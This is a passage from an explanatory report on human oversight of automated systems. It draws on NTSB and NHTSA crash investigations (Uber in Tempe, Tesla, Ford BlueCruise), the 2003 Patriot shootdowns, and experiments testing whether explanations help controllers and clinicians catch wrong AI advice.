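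The pass mark would be difficult to set. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one crew in 100 would accept a particular piece of bad advice, a manufacturer would, by the 3/n rule, need to test about 300 crews in a simulator, and all of them would have to reject it.

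## Accident investigations in which operators misjudged the automation

Researchers can use simulator trials to estimate how operators will respond when a system goes wrong. Accident investigators instead start with an operator who responded too late or not at all, and try to establish what that person could see, what they believed and what they would have needed to know.

### Tempe, second by second

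At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was driving itself round an 11.2-mile loop of mapped streets, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

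The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labeled each detected object, for example as "vehicle", "bicycle", "pedestrian" or "other", and used the label and the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | none yet | none yet | The operator looks down |
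| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | The car is 350 feet away at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | The car leaves a bend, 243 feet away |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Not moving, or along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer round her |
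| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering round her is no longer possible; a one-second hold on braking begins |
| about 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The hold ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman early enough. But whenever her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, and it couldn't work out her direction of travel from a single position. Instead, it treated an object labeled "other" as stationary and usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. So it kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's path, although she was walking steadily into it.

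The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk. If it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it might still have predicted her path from her movement.

Uber's engineers had capped automatic emergency braking at 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could do on that road, and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a crash required harder braking than these limits allowed, the software waited one second, without alerting the operator, in case the hazard was a false alarm or the operator took over. After that second, it braked as hard as the limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The car therefore braked gently when a collision was unavoidable, even though braking hard could have made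 it less severe.

Removing the one-second wait alone would not have slowed the car much. Under Uber's limit, braking took 1.4 seconds to build up to the maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures puts the impact speed at about 35 mph instead of 39, or about 23 mph with the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash.

The Volvo also came with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving system was on, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk across the road. The braking system prevented a collision in 17, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. However, the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph,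 the top of the range in which the system was meant to work for pedestrians.

### What the operator could see and what she believed

The operator had a clear line of sight to the woman from the moment the car detected her. Four days later, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That officer knew whom to look for, so NTSB estimated more cautiously that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time to stop.

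The operator's phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. The tablet displayed the route and the car's movement but did not warn her that braking was on hold.

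The operator's behaviour on video suggests, though it cannot prove, that she did not expect to have to intervene. She had completed this loop 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. On her previous lap that evening, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same road. A car at 45 mph travels a third of a mile in that time.

The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor because the operator had completed at least three weeks of training that covered the system's limitations. Trainees also practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians, including some who crossed in the wrong place.

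### Which faults understanding could have fixed

An operator who knew nothing about labels or braking limits would probably have prevented this crash by watching the road, because she only had to recognise a person in front of the car. In that sense, the crash happened because the operator was not paying attention, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

The operator might still have kept her eyes on the road if she had fully understood how late the alarm could sound. A person who expects an alarm before anything serious happens has a reason to relax, but this car's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the software had no plan left for avoiding the crash. But Uber's operators also knew that using a phone could get them fired, and between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 of them doing it, retraining nine and dismissing nine.

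Uber's managers had more to gain from understanding people better. In autumn 2017 they cut the crew from two operators to one, which let them put more cars on the road. A second operator might have spotted the woman or objected to the first one watching a television programme. Cameras in the cars filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. After the crash Uber brought back the second operator and installed a system that alerts the crew when the driver looks away for several seconds.

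Better understanding by the operator could not have fixed the software, and most of its faults were not typical of neural networks. Engineers had written the rules that discarded earlier positions, delayed braking and ruled out hard braking in an unavoidable crash, and a reviewer could have challenged each rule by reading it. A requirement to account for people crossing away from crosswalks is also easy to write down. Uber changed these rules within nine months, and in its own simulation the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The unstable labels are harder to fix because it is hard to specify what a pedestrian looks like.

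### Tesla's Autopilot

One test car with one distracted operator is weak evidence about operators in general. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had far more cases when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot, which steers within a lane and keeps a set speed and distance from the car ahead, but which the driver must supervise constantly.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. They sorted the other 467 into three groups, which require different knowledge from drivers.

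| What happened | Crashes | What the driver needed |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 | To be watching |
| The driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and the car left the road | 111 | To know that the steering was off |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 | To know that Tesla advised against using Autopilot there |

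According to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*, drivers in 78 of the crashes NHTSA investigated had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer. A car at 65 mph travels about 480 feet in five seconds.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla's Autopilot was easy to switch on and took so much control that it gave drivers confidence, but it had weak checks on whether they were paying attention. This left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. At least 13 fatal crashes involved misuse that Tesla could have foreseen.

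The two smaller groups make up 55 per cent of the 467 crashes, and in these, knowing a specific fact might have changed the outcome. For example, a driver who knows that the automatic steering is off will hold the wheel. NHTSA inferred what these drivers expected from the crashes, its own tests of the cars, human-factors assessments and comparisons with other manufacturers' systems, but it did not ask the drivers what they had believed. Some of the 145 might also have crashed anyway, since drivers slide off wet roads without any automation.

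In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly all those it had on US roads, to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened another into whether the fix worked. Quartz reported that cars with the new software had also crashed and that the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns.

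### Ford's driver monitor

Newer driver-assistance systems use a camera to check where the driver is looking, which addresses the weakness that NHTSA found in Autopilot. However, NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 that showed how a driver can pass this check without watching the road. Both involved a 2022 Ford with BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways.

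In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford traveling at 75 mph at night hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. Neither the driver nor the car braked. The driver had been following directions on the central screen to a charging station, and he looked at the road for about one second at most in the last five seconds before the crash. The driver monitor had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but during those last five seconds it classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

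Ford's monitor warned drivers who looked away for more than five consecutive seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, while watching the road only 4 per cent of the time. At 75 mph, the car travels more than 500 feet during each 4.8-second look away.

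The driver probably believed that the car would slow down for an obstacle. But Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond, at speeds above 65 mph, to vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. The sensors can confuse signs and bridges with stopped vehicles, and braking for a sign or bridge would endanger the traffic behind. The separate emergency braking system was on, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such a system to recognise a stationary vehicle with enough confidence in these conditions. Uber's engineers had made a similar choice in the Tempe case. To avoid false alarms, they accepted that the car would miss some real hazards and relied on the operator to catch them.

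NTSB judged that the driver understood how BlueCruise worked and what its limits were, and attributed the crash to distraction and overreliance. Its evidence that he understood the system is rather weak. He had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and talked knowledgeably about the system to Ford staff, but he declined an interview with NTSB. The owner's manual did not mention that at speeds above 65 mph the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles, and the speed limit on that road was 70. That limitation was probably the most useful thing he could have known. He might have kept looking at the screen even if he had known about it, but the crash does not show that a well-informed driver did so.

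Better knowledge of the automation would have helped the driver in Philadelphia less, because alcohol had impaired her and she was probably using her phone. She hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing both drivers. The monitor could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. BlueCruise also allowed her speed, because drivers could set the speed-limit function to as much as 20 mph over the limit or leave it off. NTSB has asked Ford to make the monitor detect repeated short glances away and phones in the line of sight, and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use.

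### Cameras that cannot see

The driver in San Antonio could have seen the problem by looking up, but a driver may find it harder to tell when a camera's picture is degraded. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is designed to do more than Autopilot but still requires supervision, relies on cameras alone to detect the road. Tesla added software to detect when sun glare, fog or dust degrades the picture.

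NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software either did not detect that its view was impaired or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

These drivers could see the glare or dust, and some might have guessed that it affected the cameras too, but they could not tell how much of the scene the software was missing. That information had to come from the car, through an input monitor of the kind EASA asks for. Tesla had such a monitor, but it often failed. A driver who took the absence of a warning to mean that the cameras were unaffected was worse off than one who knew about these failures.

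In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA was still collecting evidence on 2 July, the date of its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

The mismatch that NHTSA described in 2024 has persisted in newer systems and at a second manufacturer. Before the Autopilot investigation began, NTSB had already named overreliance as a cause of crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. The newer cases show that drivers can also rely too much on the monitors meant to protect them.

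Not every publicized crash involving automation fits this pattern. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). A month later, federal investigators said that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026), which overrode the system (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026). A driver's account of who or what was in control may be misleading even if it is sincere.

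### Patriot missiles in 2003

Operators misjudged automation long before it contained neural networks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot's computers classified objects on radar using rules engineers had written about features such as speed, height and flight path.

On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming towards them. Their equipment sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically but received no answer, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. They had about a minute to decide,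 and they accepted the classification and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system had classified it as a ballistic missile.

The crew that shot down the Tornado were paying attention, but they did not know that a friendly aircraft on its way home could match the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile. The board thought the definition too broad, because it covered missiles from all over the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. It also found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms.

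The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties within reach of up to 60 Patriot units, giving the batteries millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. Suppose there were two million such encounters and ten real missiles, and the system mislabelled a friendly aircraft as a missile once in every 100,000 encounters. It would be right about friendly aircraft 99.999 per cent of the time, yet it would display 20 false missiles alongside the ten real ones, so two out of three missile symbols would be false. Crews could not see this from the screen, and their training had taught them to trust the software.

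The Patriot crews trusted an alarm, while the drivers in San Antonio and Tempe relied on not hearing one. They all knew what their system was for but not when it was likely to be wrong. That is harder to tell operators when the system is a neural network. Engineers could have read Patriot's written criteria, noticed that a descending aircraft might meet them and warned the crews. With a network, they would have to find such cases through testing or accidents.

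### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study crashes, so they rarely learn about the times an operator prevented one. The Tempe data include a small exception. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the operator that the system was switching itself off, and she took control within three seconds. Without the later crash, nobody outside Uber would have heard of this. In San Antonio, a woman driving an ordinary car ahead of the Ford changed lanes just in time to avoid the Honda. If she had been using BlueCruise and done the same, no crash database would have recorded her lane change.

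Companies could count some of these rescues. Uber's operators, for example, had a button on the tablet to mark a takeover as critical. But public figures mostly lack the comparison needed to interpret them. In slides on crashes of automated vehicles, NHTSA (2026) counted 201 collisions in which one of the vehicles was reversing, 168 of them with no safety driver aboard. To tell whether safety drivers prevent such collisions, we would also need to know how far the vehicles drove with and without them.

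Many crashes also go unnoticed. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and about the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB called. The module that should have recorded what the Ford's sensors detected in San Antonio saved nothing about the crash. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency thinks some crashes went unreported as a result.

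Hindsight distorts how people judge the cases that do get a full investigation. Anyone who reads the Tempe timeline already knows that the object labeled "other" is a woman with a bicycle. The operator would have had to pick out that one limitation, from everything she had learned about the car, on a road where it had caused her no trouble before. Finding a missing fact after a crash is much easier than deciding in advance which ten facts a driver should remember.

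Overreliance is difficult to establish for a related reason. Drivers of cars with no automation also look at navigation screens, and some of them hit stopped vehicles. Suppose investigators found that 60 per cent of BlueCruise drivers who hit a stationary vehicle had expected the car to brake. If 60 per cent of all BlueCruise drivers expect this, the belief made no difference. If only 20 per cent do, drivers who hold it crash six times as often as those who don't. To find out which is true, the investigators would need to question drivers who had not crashed.

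## Experiments on whether explanations help operators

Unlike crash investigators, experimenters can set up a comparison group by giving some people a system's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation. They can also deliberately include some wrong advice, so they know how many errors there were to catch. If explanations protect against a system's mistakes, people who see them should reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the correct advice.

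### Five kinds of explanation

Engineers use saliency maps, also called heat maps, to examine a network. On the chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, for example, a heat map might colour an area of the lung that strongly influenced the network's output.

When the inputs are numbers, a program can instead rank them by how much each raised or lowered the output. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a network that gives doctors such a list along with its advice on insulin doses. A doctor might read that last night's high blood sugar added two units to the recommended dose and a missed meal subtracted one.

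A text reason gives the grounds in a sentence, such as how far apart an advised turn will keep two aircraft.

A constraint display shows the limits a solution must stay within, but not the network's reasoning. One example is the solution space diagram for air traffic controllers, which marks in red the headings that would bring an aircraft too close to another. Controllers can see at once whether an advised heading is outside the red, without knowing how the network arrived at it.

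Some models are simple enough to read. One that estimates the price of a New York apartment works like this:

price = a fixed amount + $350,000 × number of bathrooms + $1,000 × area in square feet

This formula is the model itself, so it cannot misdescribe it. A heat map or ranking usually comes from a second calculation on a trained network, and that calculation may not reflect what the network did. A text reason from a separate program has the same weakness, which is why EASA's one-sentence objective on validity is so hard to meet. A constraint display does not describe the network, so it cannot misrepresent it, though it can be wrong about the traffic.

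### Four things an experiment can measure

An experimenter testing the night-time diversion adviser could ask captains whether they like its explanations, ask whether they understand why it gave its advice, or count how often they accept that advice. The experimenter could also plant bad recommendations and count how many the captains reject, which is the only one of these measures that bears directly on safety.

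Suppose a captain receives 100 recommendations, accepts the 90 good ones and rejects the ten bad ones. If a persuasive explanation leads the captain to accept all 100, acceptance rises and the captain may well report liking and understanding the system more, but ten bad recommendations get through. An experiment that counts caught errors should also count how many good recommendations the captain accepts, because a captain could catch every error by rejecting everything.

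Ratings are a poor substitute for either count. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust scores on average, yet accepted half of them. Accuracy can also mislead if all the advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an improvement, but it used only cases with correct advice, so an explanation that just made people more likely to follow advice would also have raised accuracy.

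### The MAHALO trials

MAHALO, a European research project, tested two ways of making a machine's advice easier for air traffic controllers to work with. One was to explain the advice, and the other was to make it resemble what the controller would have done. Westin, Borst and colleagues describe trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Faulty data ruled out two controllers, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

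Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. In each one, two aircraft at the same altitude were heading for the same point. Four to six weeks later, the same people supervised an automated agent that detected conflicts and advised a turn for one of the aircraft. The advice came in three styles:

- personal, based on what that controller tended to do
- group, based on what the controllers as a whole tended to do
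- optimised, from a learning program that took no account of the controllers' choices

The experiment also varied transparency across three levels. At the lowest level, the controller saw only a line showing the new heading. The middle level added the solution space diagram, and the highest added a text reason that included the distance the system aimed to keep between the aircraft. Each controller completed 18 runs, covering all nine combinations in each of two traffic scenarios.

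The team had planned to train a network on each controller's own solutions, but six solutions to each conflict were too few for it to learn reliably. So they looked for consistent patterns in each person's solutions and built 34 personal models by hand. This was difficult because most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way every time. They varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it, and how far apart they kept the two aircraft.

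The researchers measured whether controllers accepted or changed the advice, how much they agreed with it, how similar they found it to their own solution, how well they said they understood it, their workload, their response time, and how much they altered the planned distance between the aircraft. The style of the advice had a main effect on several of these measures, though not always in the same direction.

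| Scenario | Advice that controllers agreed with most | Advice whose planned distance they altered most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised | Personal and group (about 1.6 and 1.5 nautical miles, against 0.5 for optimised) |
| Italy, B | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised | Optimised (2.0 nautical miles, against 0.7 for personal and 1.5 for group) |
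| Sweden, B | Personal and group | Optimised |

In the scenario in the first row, the Italian controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solutions than the advice meant to copy them. They seem to have preferred whatever matched their strategy, and the hand-built models did not always match it, so this row may not be evidence against personal advice.

Transparency had no main effect. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they saw more. To look for a reason, Westin and colleagues split the controllers by how much distance they usually kept between aircraft. In Italy's second scenario, when the text reason accompanied optimised advice, the median change in distance was zero among controllers whose habits were close to the advice and 2.57 nautical miles among those whose habits were further from it. Westin and colleagues infer that the explanation made it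 easier for people to see that the advice differed from what they would have chosen.

That account of what an explanation should do is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The groups had seven or nine people each. Seven measures, three levels of transparency and four combinations of place and scenario allowed 84 comparisons, and about four of these would look significant by chance. Eleven looked significant, one of them in the opposite direction.

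None of the seven measures tested whether controllers caught a wrong advisory. The optimised advice aimed to keep the aircraft between 6.6 and 10.7 nautical miles apart, and the usual minimum is 5, so a controller who changed it was expressing a preference, not correcting a dangerous mistake. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, conclude from the project that controllers do not need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing. But the operator's job is to judge whether it is. Advice that copies a controller's habits may make this harder, because the controller has little reason to question a mistake they would also have made.

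The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, recognises the gap. It argues, as a thought experiment, that if the automation worked badly, good transparency should lower acceptance. To test this, the team would have had to include bad advice deliberately.

### Two more projects with controllers

*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) reported on a similar task with 21 people, 11 of them experts (mostly instructors) and ten of them students close to finishing their training. The system searched for a good set of flight paths by repeatedly altering and recombining candidate solutions, so it was not a neural network. Participants saw its solution in one of three forms. The first was the solution by itself. The second added a heat map of the airspace, with green for paths that had worked in the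 search and red for paths that had led to conflicts. The third was a storyboard, a series of pictures showing the solution unfolding, an alternative, and the latest moment at which a turn would still work.

All 11 experts preferred the solution by itself, mainly because they could decide faster. They worried that the heat map would hide important information on the radar screen. Six of the ten students also preferred the solution by itself, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Overall, participants rated the plain solution easier to understand than the storyboard. These are ratings from a small sample, and the experts already knew displays similar to the plain one. The researchers also recorded brain activity to try to measure acceptance without relying on what people said. The experts' brain activity suggested that they favoured the storyboard, contrary to their ratings,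 but the difference could have been chance.

The comments are more informative. Some participants, mostly students, said that a proposal unlike their own made them doubt their own solution. If the proposal were wrong, that doubt could lead them to give up a correct answer. Hurter and colleagues included no deliberately wrong proposals, so they could not measure how often this happens. Several controllers thought explanations would be more useful in training than during live traffic.

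The TAPAS project, which Valle, Lema and colleagues describe in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, reached a similar conclusion. It tested one system that plans traffic flow a day ahead and another that resolves conflicts between aircraft in the air. The planning system explained its reasoning in detail through a decision tree trained to imitate the network's choices. Users thought these explanations would help in certification and training but said they would not consult them at work. They already relied on a program that assigns delays to flights, even though they could not see how it worked, because it solved the problem they gave it. In the conflict trials, controllers cared more about whether the advice worked than why the system gave it, and they usually accepted a workable solution even if they would have chosen another.

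TAPAS came closer than the other two projects to a test of safety, because it included runs in which the automation malfunctioned. The controllers noticed every time and took over. Valle and colleagues don't report how many controllers took part or how many malfunctions there were. Even if the controllers had caught ten malfunctions out of ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. No group worked without the display, so the experiment can't show whether the display helped.

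### Biased advice in hospitals

Medical researchers have planted errors more often. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent for inexperienced ones. The suggestions came without explanations, so the experiment shows how much accuracy explanations could help to recover.

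Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as a system without having seen its advice, and an experiment has to allow for this. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the system's wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 consultations where they saw it (57 per cent). In another 47 consultations, the system was wrong but the physicians did not see its diagnosis, and they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 (40 per cent). The difference could be due to chance.

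*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations directly. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether real patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw two cases without AI advice and six with it. In three of the six, the advice came from a reasonably accurate model, and in the other three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw an explanation in the form of a heat map over the chest X-ray.

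Someone who knew how to read the heat maps could see the bias in them. For example, one biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

| What participants saw | Diagnostic accuracy, per cent |
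|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0 |
| Standard model | 75.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7 |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9 |

The heat map recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points lost to the biased advice, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This interval rules out a full recovery, but the true effect could be anything from a slight further loss to a recovery of nearly two thirds.

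Whether a hospital gains from such a system depends on how often its advice is biased. Without heat maps, good advice adds 2.9 points and biased advice subtracts 11.3, so the system does more harm than good once the advice is biased in more than about one case in five. With heat maps, the figures are 4.4 and 9.1, and the threshold rises to about one in three. This is the most favorable interpretation of the heat maps' effect, and it depends on small differences that could be due to chance.

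### A model anyone could read

A heat map might fail because it is vague or inaccurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by using the apartment formula. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 members of the public used the model's estimates to help them estimate what apartments had sold for. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, some saw the formula and others saw only its result. The formula had either two inputs or eight, but for nearly every apartment both versions gave the same rounded estimate. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

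People who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's estimates. They also reported more confidence in the model than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not follow its estimates more closely on ordinary apartments, even though people would have done better on average by accepting them.

People's ability to catch errors was tested with a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the model's estimate, which is far too much for a one-bedroom home. People who had seen the formula corrected the estimate less than those who had not (p = 0.003). The result was the same in a repeat with 750 new people and prices at a tenth of the New York level.

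In the third experiment, about 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they knew that a model existed, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's numbers had distracted people from the strange layout, and that people who have already looked at an apartment themselves are less likely to miss it. They tested this with another 800 people, some of whom saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message led people to correct the model more, whether or not they saw the formula. Without the message, seeing the formula was again a disadvantage.

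The participants were members of the public guessing prices with nothing at stake, and the evidence on errors comes from only a few unusual apartments. A valuer would probably notice the three bathrooms without help. But people who could predict the model well in ordinary cases were worse at noticing the case where it went wrong, and regulators tend to treat these two abilities as one.

The formula did help the researchers, who chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the formula that the model would overprice it. Like developers and certification staff, they had time to search for weak points and knew they were looking for them. A participant with one apartment on the screen was in the position of an operator.

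### Reviews and trials from 2025 and 2026

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of tasks in which each answer was right or wrong. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of this gain came from the advice, as explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations compared with advice alone. If people's scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, explanations add less than one percentage point.

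The added benefit was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, such as those with unclear random assignment. It was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk and 0.05 in those with the lowest, where it may have been zero. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that rank or highlight inputs, explanations that use examples, and explanations that show what would change the answer. Total accuracy counts decisions made with both good and bad advice, so if the system was usually right, an explanation that made people accept more of both could still appear to help slightly.

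In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), text explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as a sign that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

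Recent work with medical professionals is mostly consistent with this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI advice, and to 88.5 per cent when a heat map was added, but the second rise was not significant. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. It also reports that explanations sometimes helped but occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

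Explanations did help in some experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites one in which they improved clinicians' overall performance across correct and incorrect recommendations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies with different tasks. In one task, participants given a language model's explanations often agreed with correct advice but recovered least often from incorrect advice, though the differences were not significant. In another, one form of explanation had the best results on both measures. An average effect near zero may therefore include some designs that help and others that do harm.

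Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, offer a reason. They re-examined 74 studies that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had reviewed in 2024, comparing the performance of people and AI together with that of whichever was better alone. In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session without practice, and only ten of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers. When people had explanations but no feedback on their answers, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero.

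This makes sense, because people cannot learn what a suspicious heat map looks like if nobody tells them which advice was wrong. But no study in the set randomly assigned feedback, so the studies that gave it may differ from the others in other ways. Feedback is also scarce in many safety-critical jobs, including the captain's choice of a diversion airport. A simulator can provide it, which fits the controllers' view that explanations belong in training. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts who first received an explanation of an AI's overall logic judged their own ability better and delegated tasks to the AI more often and more effectively.

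The newer work gives more precise figures, but not for air traffic control, where none of the three projects compared how many planted errors controllers caught with and without explanations. To detect reliably that explanations raise the share of errors caught from 40 to 50 per cent, a trial would need about 770 planted errors, half of them with explanations. MAHALO's 32 controllers would have had to face 24 each. By then they would know that the system often failed and would watch it more closely than one that had been right for months. The medical trials have this problem too, since three of the six AI-assisted cases in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues came with biased advice. In that respect, their results may overstate how many errors people would catch in daily use.

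### Poor explanations and costly checks

One objection to these experiments is that they tested bad explanations. This has some force for heat maps, which show what parts of an image influenced the network's output but not what it detected there, and which clinicians may not know how to read. Jabbour told her university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating, and called for better tools. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives some support to the idea that an explanation's content matters. Earlier studies of fact-checking had found that fluent summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. This study used explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and explained how they supported the verdict. People who saw them did not rely on wrong advice more than people who saw no explanation, but that does not show that the explanations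 helped people catch errors.

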